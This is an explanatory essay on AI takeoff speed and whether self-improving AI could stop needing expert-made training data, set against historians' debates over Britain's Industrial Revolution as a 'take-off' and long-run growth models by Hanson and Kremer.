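# AI takeoff speed and whether AI can outgrow its need for expert knowledge

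## What a takeoff point is, and what counts as expert knowledge

AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its progress speeds up sharply. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts. Many accounts also include a takeoff point, after which AI systems are good enough at AI research to build better successors, making progress self-reinforcing. Researchers disagree about whether such a point exists and what would happen to human expertise after it. Developers now train AI systems largely on material that people have written, answered or graded, much of it by experts. A system past the takeoff point might still need a great deal of this material, or hardly any.

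The term "takeoff", which the economist W. W. Rostow had earlier applied to industrialising countries, has no settled meaning in AI. Fortune (2025) defined it as the moment AI begins to improve itself, in an article about *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started." Fourteen months later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals and that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Altman's statement is compatible with that report if "takeoff" means only that AI has begun to help with its own development, but not if it means that AI can do without people.

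### From Turing's atomic pile to Good's explosion

The idea of a takeoff threshold is older than the term "takeoff". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described one while answering Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. On her view, Turing wrote, a machine responds to an idea from a person and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below a certain size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a small proportion were "supercritical" and might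 turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

Suppose each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average. One idea from outside then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99, and it has no limit when *k* is 1 or above. The comparison has lasted because a small improvement in the machine makes little difference when *k* is far below 1 and an enormous difference when *k* is close to 1. But the formula holds *k* constant, and in research the easy ideas may go first, in which case *k* falls as the work proceeds and the reaction dies out after a promising start. Turing did not claim to have a proof, and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

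Turing's practical proposal bears more directly on expert knowledge. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and guessed that its program would need at most about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. To save time, he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. An experimenter would build one such "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another, much as evolution does but with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The plan removes most of the hand-written program but still needs a teacher, since Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much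 work as educating a human child.

In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). But the argument that later writers repeat comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Chalmers quotes the argument in full in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

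Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would design all the later ones, so human knowledge would no longer be needed after the first. He declined to guess what principles those later designs would use.

Good's argument is weakest in the step from a better machine to an explosion. His premises guarantee that the first machine can improve on human designs, but not that its successor will find the next improvement as easy or that the gains will stay as large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes in the explosion, wrote a long paper in 2013 that mainly asks what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. If returns shrink quickly, Good's machine produces a few improved successors and then very little further progress.

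### Measuring takeoff by the clock and by the economy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human level to one that is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff that lasts months as fast, so a four-month transition is moderate in Bostrom's scheme and fast in theirs.

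Bostrom put the mechanism into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because the achievement would attract money and later because the AI would contribute to the work. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The discussion under *Superintelligence 6* raises the good objection that effort on all kinds of projects rises constantly, yet no project has grown to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own inputs. The formula is true by definition, so any conclusion about takeoff speed depends on how large the two quantities are.

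In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure of takeoff speed that does not require defining human level or superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It is fast if no such four-year interval comes before the one-year doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of about a dozen meanings of the word, adds a third case, in which world output never doubles in a single year. It calls this "no takeoff", which could happen even if people build superintelligent computers.

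The same takeoff can be fast by one measure and slow by the other. Suppose world output stands at 100 at the start of 2030. AI systems that are still worse than people at many tasks spread through the economy, and output grows by 19 percent a year, reaching 200 at the start of 2034. That week a laboratory finishes the first fully human-level system, which improves itself into a superintelligence in five days. By the start of 2035 output has reached 400. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure, because the transition from human level to superintelligence took five days, but slow by Christiano's, because output completed a four-year doubling before it doubled in one year. Conversely, if a human-level system takes twenty-five years to become superintelligent, while the economy grows at its usual 3 percent a year and then suddenly doubles in a year, the takeoff is slow by Bostrom's measure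 and fast by Christiano's.

"Slow" in Christiano's sense therefore means something like "with a run-up". A blog post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how steep the run-up can be. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as much, the total doubles from 2 to 4, counting human output as 1. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of human output. AI growth alone therefore almost doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. So the takeoff counts as slow, although AI output went from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years. If AI output had quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only half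 of human output, too early for a four-year doubling to have finished, and the takeoff would count as fast. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the term because it expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, if anything.

Economic measures also depend on things besides AI. Regulators may keep a highly capable system off the market, for example, which is one reason the *Takeoff speeds report*, a modelling study by Tom Davidson, distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of AI's effects on the world. Ajeya Cotra suggests a measure somewhere between the two in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual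 work of their scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think the answer will soon be centuries. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect a modest speed-up, or only enough extra progress to offset stagnation.

### Three thresholds

None of these measures settles what happens to the people involved. When someone claims that AI has passed a takeoff point, or soon will, the claim may concern any of three thresholds:

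1. Training no longer needs much expert data.
2. Progress continues without human workers.
3. Each step of progress comes faster than the last.

They are easy to confuse because Good's story crosses all three at once. In general, crossing one implies nothing about the next.

A chess program that improves by playing against itself needs no games by masters, so it has crossed the threshold on expert data. Its progress can still slow down. If it gains 400 rating points on its first day of practice, 200 on the second and 100 on the third, and the daily gain keeps halving, it will never gain more than 800 points in total. It also still depends on human workers. People wrote the learning program and bought the computers, and when the gains run out, people will have to find another way to improve it.

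Progress without human workers doesn't imply acceleration either. Suppose AI systems do all the work in a laboratory. The first generation designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The systems never quite stop improving, but their total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the same distinction. It says an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop, in which models keep producing better models, and that the loop must also be self-amplifying, with each gain bigger than the last and no friction building up. Forecasters reduce the question of acceleration to a single number, *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Acceleration is also possible with people still in the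 loop, since a field that hires more researchers every year may speed up without any self-improving machine.

Bostrom's own version of the takeoff point was "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own actions contribute more to its further improvement than the work of others does. This is a weaker condition than progress without human workers, because people may still do a good deal, but a much stronger one than AI merely helping. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google, whose search engine helps the company improve, but too little for anyone to notice. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

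### What experts supply

The threshold on expert data has its own complication because expert knowledge reaches an AI system in several forms, and developers can give up one form and rely more on another.

| Form | Example | How far one contribution goes |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A programmer enters the rule "if one method is quicker than another, do not use the slower" | Every case the rule fits |
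| Worked examples | A chemist writes out each step of a synthesis for a model to imitate | One problem, and others like it |
| Grades | A lawyer reads two contracts drafted by a model and marks the better one | One comparison |
| Marking criteria | A physician lists what a good answer about chest pain must include, such as advice to call an ambulance | Every answer to that question |
| Practice tasks | An accountant helps to build a simulated office in which a model must close a company's books | Any number of attempts |
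| Texts for pretraining | An engineer writes a textbook on bridges, with students in mind | Every model that trains on it |

The rule in the first row is close to one that Turing proposed for his child machine. Developers in 2026 mostly use the forms of expert knowledge in the lower rows. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes them enriching good internet text, paying people for "expert trajectories", which are records of a skilled person working through a task, and building practice environments in which an AI has to reproduce software that people wrote. The usual term "expert-labelled data" covers only examples that a skilled person has written, answered or graded. A company could stop buying such examples and still depend on experts for its marking criteria, its practice tasks and all the text it trains its models on.

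In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The training program shows it a passage from a very large collection, such as "the bridge failed because the steel had", and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program compares this with the word that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. It repeats this across trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it. But whoever wrote the sentence had to know why the bridge failed, so a pretrained model has drawn on a vast amount of expertise without any expert having agreed to teach it.

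Bostrom thought this store of text could contribute to a takeoff, because a human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked how a system would have reached human level without already reading most of the internet. That reader was right about language models, which got their general ability largely from reading internet text.

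Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system tries something, gets a reward if the result is good, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Turing described nearly the same procedure for his child machine and saw its main weakness. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information can reach the pupil. His example was a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren learned by heart, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. With a vocabulary of about a thousand words, each word takes ten yes-or-no answers, so a poem of two hundred words takes two thousand. Turing concluded that the machine would need some other, "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders. Pretraining now serves as that channel for language models. It also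 helps with a related problem, which is that a learner whose attempts all fail gets no rewards to learn from.

Something still has to decide whether an attempt deserves a reward. Judging a legal brief usually takes a lawyer, but for some tasks a verifier can decide instead. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one without a human judge, such as the rules of a game, a test that runs code, or a program that checks mathematical proofs.

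Verifiers are useful because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, the obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 is to divide it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), which takes twenty-three divisions to reach a factor. Checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Each extra digit in the smaller factor multiplies the number of trial divisions by nearly ten, while the check is still a single, slightly longer multiplication. Better factoring methods narrow this gap for large numbers but don't come close to removing it.

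A verifier of this kind can train a system to solve problems that its builders cannot. The computer can set any number of problems and reward the correct answers without a mathematician grading them. But people still have to write the check, and it covers only what they thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Much expert work, including the legal brief, has no check equivalent to multiplying two numbers.

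Where no verifier exists, the amount of expert material a system needs depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little data it takes to acquire a skill. If one model learns to read a certain kind of medical scan from ten thousand labelled images and another learns it equally well from a hundred, the second is a hundred times as sample-efficient, and radiologists have to label only one percent as many images. A large enough gain in sample efficiency would cross the threshold on expert data without any verifier. The most optimistic forecasts rely on such a gain. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, these forecasts have AI first automating its own research. Within months it is producing synthetic data (training data made by AI) and practice environments for its successors, and it develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people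 do.

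## The British Industrial Revolution as a take-off

The take-off hypothesis was originally about countries, and historians have had seventy years to check it. W. W. Rostow's 1956 article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* (reprinted 1971) proposed that growth centres on "a relatively brief time interval of two or three decades", during which an economy and its society change so much that growth afterwards is more or less automatic. The later argument about AI also describes a short transition followed by a process that keeps itself going. Britain is the most important historical case because it industrialised first and had no earlier example to copy.

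### Rostow's stages and dates

Four years later, *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1960) placed every society in one of five stages. In the first, a traditional society may dig new irrigation works or adopt a new crop, but its output per head has a ceiling because nobody regularly applies science to production. In the second, the preconditions for take-off, banks appear, transport improves, and in most countries a central state prevails over regional landowners. The third stage is the take-off. In the fourth, the drive to maturity, modern methods spread from a few industries to nearly all, and about sixty years after the take-off began, the society can make almost anything it chooses to. The fifth is an age of mass consumption.

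Rostow expected investment, the measurable sign of a take-off, to rise from about 5 percent of national income to 10 percent or more. The owners of new industries reinvest much of their profits in factories and equipment. The factories hire workers, whose spending supports other businesses, and more of the country's income goes to people who save and invest it.

A worked example shows why the doubling of investment would matter. Suppose a country needs £3.50 of new capital to produce an extra £1 a year, and its population grows by 1.3 percent a year. If it invests 5 percent of its income, output grows by about 1.4 percent a year, and income per person barely rises. If it invests 10 percent, output grows by nearly 2.9 percent a year, and income per person doubles in about 45 years. But 10 percent is not a threshold in this example, because each extra percentage point of investment adds the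 same small amount to growth. The rise in investment counts as a take-off only if it happens quickly and the growth then lasts.

Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783. He put those of France and the United States in the several decades before 1860, Germany's in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, and Japan's in the last quarter. He allowed exceptions to the investment rule, such as Canada and Argentina, which had invested more than 5 percent before their take-offs, largely with foreign money. He also thought that industries normally slow down as they age, so even automatic growth needed new industries to replace the old ones.

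### How the break disappeared from the figures

Simon Kuznets, who had done much to create the measurement of national income, objected that Rostow's concept of the take-off was too loose to test. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) regretted that Rostow had not specified what distinguishes modern growth from traditional growth. Kuznets could easily think of many features, including a sustained rise in output per person, a move from farms to industry and towns, and a larger share of output going into capital. These need not all change in the same twenty years. If towns grow in one half-century and investment rises in the next, the date of the take-off depends on which feature a historian uses.

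The data were also sparse. Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian, notes that the national income estimates Kuznets published in 1966 included figures from before 1850 for only three economies, and from before 1839 only for Great Britain. Some economists suspected that take-offs looked sudden only because the statistics for earlier years were missing. The dispute was still going in 1965, when Henry Rosovsky called a review article "The Take-off into Sustained Controversy", a title that Rostow quoted in his reply to the critics, *The Critics and the Evidence* (online 2012).

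Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first full set of British accounts in 1962. They found that output per head rose more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had on average over the rest of the eighteenth century, which seemed to support Rostow on growth. Their accounts supported him less on investment, since capital appeared to have built up much more gradually than he supposed.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised the figures for output growth, and most of the apparent break disappeared. Deane and Cole had converted money incomes into real output with an unsuitable price index, which exaggerated growth in the early nineteenth century. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2003) calculated that output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's figures, but by only 29 percent on Crafts's. Estimates for the middle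 of the nineteenth century hardly changed, so the revision raised the estimate for 1760, from about 53 percent of the 1831 level to about 78 percent. Much of the growth historians had credited to the Industrial Revolution must have happened before it.

Broadberry and colleagues then built up a new series from the output of each part of the economy, going back to 1270. It broadly confirmed the revision and made growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century slightly slower still. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, compared growth rates from the early 1980s, which for this period still relied on Deane and Cole, with rates that use the newer data. All are in percent a year:

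| Period | Output, older | Output, revised | Output per unit of labour, older | Output per unit of labour, revised | Capital, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.67 | – | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.50 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 1.59 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5 | 2.36 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2 | 2.38 | 2.2 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
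| 1873–1913 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.90 |

The older figures give one average for 1761–1800, which appears in two rows, and their next two periods are 1801–1830 and 1831–1860. For years before 1856, they measure labour by the number of workers, while the revised figures use hours.

On the older figures, output per worker grew four times as fast after 1800 as before, which fits a take-off except for the exact date. On the revised figures, output per hour grew by 0.46 percent a year in Rostow's decades, and its growth then slowed to 0.29 percent, a rate that would take about 240 years to double it. The large increases came after 1830 and after 1856. Crafts describes "a slow acceleration of growth and no Rostovian take off". The estimates of hours are the weakest part of the revised series, and Crafts warns that they are not very reliable. But the main rival estimates, by Hans-Joachim Voth,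 show people working much longer hours in 1800 than in 1760, which would mean that output per hour fell over those forty years.

Rostow was roughly right about when Britain began investing a larger share of its income. The share of income that a country adds to its capital each year equals the growth rate of capital times the ratio of capital to income. Capital and output grew at nearly the same rate until 1830, so this ratio hardly changed, and the rise in capital growth from 0.70 to 1.50 percent means that the share roughly doubled after 1780. But if capital was worth three and a half years' income, as in the earlier example, the share rose only from about 2.5 percent to about 5, and it did not reach 10 percent until after 1830. Growth in output per hour did not speed up until thirty years after the rise in investment.

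### When productivity began to grow

A different method, which does not depend on estimates of national output, puts the beginning much earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, inferred English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, so wages fall as the population rises. In its simplest form the relation is:

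*w* = φ + *a* − α*l*

Here *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. If α is one half and a plague kills half the workforce, wages rise by about 41 percent even though productivity has not changed. Once the population has recovered, any remaining change in wages reflects a change in productivity, so if wages are 20 percent above their level before the plague, productivity has risen by 20 percent.

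Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death of 1348, which shows how wages respond to a sudden loss of workers. By 1630 England had about the same population and wages as in 1300. During the seventeenth century both began to rise together. From this Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

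Productivity began to grow in 1600, but so slowly that it would have needed about 350 years to double. Broadberry and colleagues, by contrast, find that income per person rose slowly from 1270. Both results can be right, because income per person also rises when a plague leaves more land for each survivor.

How sharp the later acceleration looks depends on how the model treats land. Steam engines burned coal, so people no longer needed land to grow all their fuel and fodder, and land became less important to production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before industrialisation, but by only 0.29 percent by 1860. When they instead hold the importance of land constant, they estimate nineteenth-century productivity growth at 16 percent a decade. The model then counts the declining need for land as productivity growth rather than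 as a separate change in the structure of the economy, which makes the break around 1800 much bigger.

### A large change without a date

The Industrial Revolution was still large after these revisions. On Crafts and Harley's figures, British industrial output grew almost tenfold between 1760 and 1861. Total output grew fivefold while the population tripled, so output per person rose by about 65 percent. Such a large change can still be hard to date, because a fast-growing sector adds little to total growth while it is small. The economic historian Joel Mokyr illustrated this with a calculation that Wrigley repeats. In his example, a modern sector makes up 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while the traditional sector makes up the other 90 percent and grows by 1 percent. The whole economy grows by 1.3 percent. The two sectors take 74 years to become equal in size, and even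 then total growth is only 2.5 percent.

In this imaginary economy, neither sector speeds up. Total growth rises to about 1.7 percent after 37 years only because the fast sector becomes a larger part of the whole, and no single year stands out. Even with perfect data on the whole economy, a statistician would have noticed nothing unusual when the modern sector began, perhaps with a single mill.

Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added at most 0.014 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, because few industries used it and the early engines were poor. A take-off may be easier to find in a single sector. R. V. Jackson, who gave more weight to the fast-growing industries, found signs of a break in industrial output as early as the 1780s. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts later raised his own estimate of productivity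 growth in industry, though not to the level that writers before the 1980s had claimed. Rostow may have been roughly right about a take-off in some British industries but wrong about one in the British economy as a whole.

Like his dates, his belief that growth would afterwards be automatic does not fit the evidence. Growth in output per hour halved after 1873, as the table shows. It reached its highest rate, 3.74 percent a year, between 1950 and 1973, and fell to 0.07 percent between 2007 and 2016. British growth has lasted two centuries, longer than any earlier period of growth there, but it has not kept accelerating and has at times nearly stopped.

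### Mokyr on knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for explaining why growth lasted. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the award, describes his distinction between two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as recipes and technical drawings. Propositional knowledge describes the regularities in nature that explain why the instructions work. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors had plenty of prescriptive knowledge but little propositional knowledge. They built useful devices such as the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press, but when they did not know why a device worked, they could improve it only by trial and error. They also wasted effort on perpetual motion and on turning other metals into gold.

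The steam engine shows what an explanation adds to a recipe. The engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Someone could copy the engine from the recipe alone, but someone who knows that the air does the pushing can also calculate the force. The air presses with roughly ten tonnes on each square metre, so a piston half a metre across gets at most about two tonnes of force and one twice as wide gets eight. They can also see that atmospheric pressure limits the design, and that high-pressure steam could overcome the limit. Work on engines also contributed to science. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get out of its heat, and his answer helped to found thermodynamics.

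Mokyr dates the improvement in the exchange between science and invention to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when scientists began to insist on exact measurement and repeatable experiments. Inventors and scientists then had more to learn from each other. This closely resembles Turing's atomic pile, in which one idea sets off others, but with inventions in place of ideas.

The comparison shows that a society can cross a real threshold without noticing. Suppose each invention used to prompt 0.95 others and now prompts 1.05. A hundred inventions lead directly to 95 more in the first case and 105 in the second, a difference too small to notice. After ten rounds the numbers are about 60 and 163, and after fifty they are about 8 and 1,147. The point at which inventions began to replace themselves could therefore have been real but detectable only generations later.

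Mokyr's explanation does not cover everything. The entry on him in Econlib, an online economics library, gives the spinning jenny as a counterexample. Its inventor, James Hargreaves, was a tinkerer who needed no scientific principle to link several spindles together. Many of the period's famous inventions were like this, which suggests that science mattered more for sustaining growth than for starting it. That would fit growth rates, which rose mainly after 1830.

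Explanations were also useless without people who could build things. Mokyr stresses that Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a product that sold, which nobody had been able to do with Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of a helicopter. He adds that society had to tolerate the losses that new machines imposed on established trades. British growth did feed on itself, because each kind of knowledge helped to produce more of the other, but skilled people carried out every step. The process made their expertise more valuable and never came close to replacing it.

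### Rival accounts: wages and coal

Robert Allen, another economic historian, emphasises prices. Labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour. Suppose a machine costs £20 a year to run and does the work of one man. An employer who pays that man £30 a year will buy it, but one in a poorer country who pays £15 will not, even if both know the same mechanics. In Allen's account, knowledge made the machines possible, but wages and coal prices determined where they were worth developing.

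Wrigley also writes about coal, but he asks why growth did not stop. Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which fed the workers and horses and supplied the firewood. The sunlight Britain receives each year has as much energy as about 22 billion tons of coal, but its plants could capture at most the equivalent of about 40 million tons, and people could use only part of that. Land that grew timber for the ironworks could not also grow food for the workers, so each expansion made the next one harder.

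Coal removed this limit. By the early nineteenth century, British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year, about seven times the output of all of continental Europe. Wrigley cites a rule of thumb that each ton of coal a year frees one hectare that would otherwise have to grow firewood. By that measure, replacing Britain's coal with firewood would have required a forest nearly as large as Great Britain. At first coal supplied only heat, but the steam engine turned that heat into motion, which allowed coal to replace horses as well.

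The Dutch Republic shows how England's growth might have ended. It had grown rich a century before England in much the same way, with productive farms, busy towns and cheap fuel from peat. Then it stalled, and the share of its people living in towns of 5,000 or more fell from about 34 percent in 1700 to about 30 percent in 1800. Adam Smith expected England to stall too once it had acquired all the riches that its soil, climate and situation allowed. Instead, England's output per head kept rising slowly, even during the fastest population growth in its history, which by earlier experience should have made people poorer. Wrigley concludes that the key feature of the Industrial Revolution was less an acceleration than "the absence of any deceleration".

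A break of this kind can't show up as a kink in a graph, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without coal. This makes the claim hard to test, since the test depends on how closely the Netherlands resembles an England without coal, and the Dutch economy may have stalled for other reasons. Bouscasse and colleagues give Wrigley some support, because they attribute much of nineteenth-century growth to the falling importance of land. Their work supports him less on the seventeenth century, when productivity began to rise long before steam power. For that period they suggest causes such as printing and literacy, the decline of feudalism and the growth of foreign trade. The accounts also overlap, because a steam engine needed both cheap coal and someone who understood atmospheric pressure. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*,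 a review of the research, Crafts (2021) reports that historians still disagree about why technological progress sped up, though the evidence has improved a great deal.

### What economic historians have said about AI

Crafts (2021) applied this history to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*. He looked at steam, electricity and computing, which all found uses across the economy. Each had a big effect on productivity, but only after a delay, which was long for steam and electricity. He argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which did little for productivity at first but raised the pace of technological progress in the long run. He thought AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it might raise the productivity of research.

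The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's study, attributes the delays to gradual improvements in the technology, a slow fall in the price of the equipment, and the time that firms need to reorganise their work. A December article from the IMF (2025) also called AI a new method of invention and drew on Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, more than a century after the first engine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the prize, connected Mokyr's work with AI in its October 2025 account, writing that AI could strengthen the exchange between practical and explanatory knowledge and so speed up the accumulation of both.

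These statements are cautious, and none includes a date. If AI follows the pattern of steam, people who wait for a jump in national productivity will learn of the change decades late. But steam's delay is weak evidence of how long AI's would be. Much of that delay was the time needed to improve engines, cut their cost and rebuild workplaces around them, and a technology that speeds up research might shorten some of those steps. The British record also contains no method of invention that worked without human inventors, so we can't use it to estimate how fast such a method would spread.

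## Forecasts of a new growth era drawn from world economic history

Some forecasters look beyond a few centuries of British history to world population and output over ten thousand years or more. Growth has sped up enormously over that period, and they ask what would happen if it sped up again. Some see long eras of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. Others see a single curve that has been accelerating all along, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as bumps on it. Both readings rest on very poor data and lead to forecasts that sound absurd.

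### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the version with jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford De Long and replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, partly from genetics. He then looked for a few exponential curves that would together reproduce the whole series. An exponential curve always takes the same time to double. Three of them were enough for two million years of output, and Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison:

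| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output (or brain size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time applies only to the industrial mode. The world economy as a whole was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote because, in his model, the old, slow mode still lowered the overall growth rate.

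To project the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the jump to it would resemble one of the earlier jumps. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode is 250 times as fast as industry, matching the jump from hunting to farming, output will double every 1.3 weeks. If it matches the jump from farming to industry, output will double every 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

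The precision comes from having only three jumps to compare, one of which concerns brains rather than economies. It also depends on how the curves are combined. When Hanson added them up, he needed an extra growth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, but the fit was almost as good, and the next doubling time came out anywhere between two and a half weeks and four years. Even doubling in four years would be extraordinary. In a popular version, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month, but the figures he uses, a current doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold, give three weeks to three months.

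The date of the next growth mode is even harder to estimate than its speed. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976, respectively. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition forty years too late. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method estimated speeds better than dates.

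### People, ideas and more people

The other reading began with a notorious 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, presumably as a joke.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic explanation for a curve of this shape. An idea costs the same to discover whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same chance of discovering something, then twice as many people will make twice as many discoveries. For most of history better technology led to more people, not richer people, and the extra people made further discoveries. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

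growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* ÷ α

Here *p* is population, *g* is each person's research productivity, and α measures how strongly extra workers push down incomes, as in the equation for English wages. If α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology can support about 3 percent more people before income falls back to its original level.

The growth rate depends on *p*. Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double. It then has twice as many inventors, so its growth rate doubles and the next doubling takes 500 years, followed by 250, 125 and so on. Under exponential growth, every doubling would take 1,000 years. In Kremer's loop, any number of doublings takes less than 2,000 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

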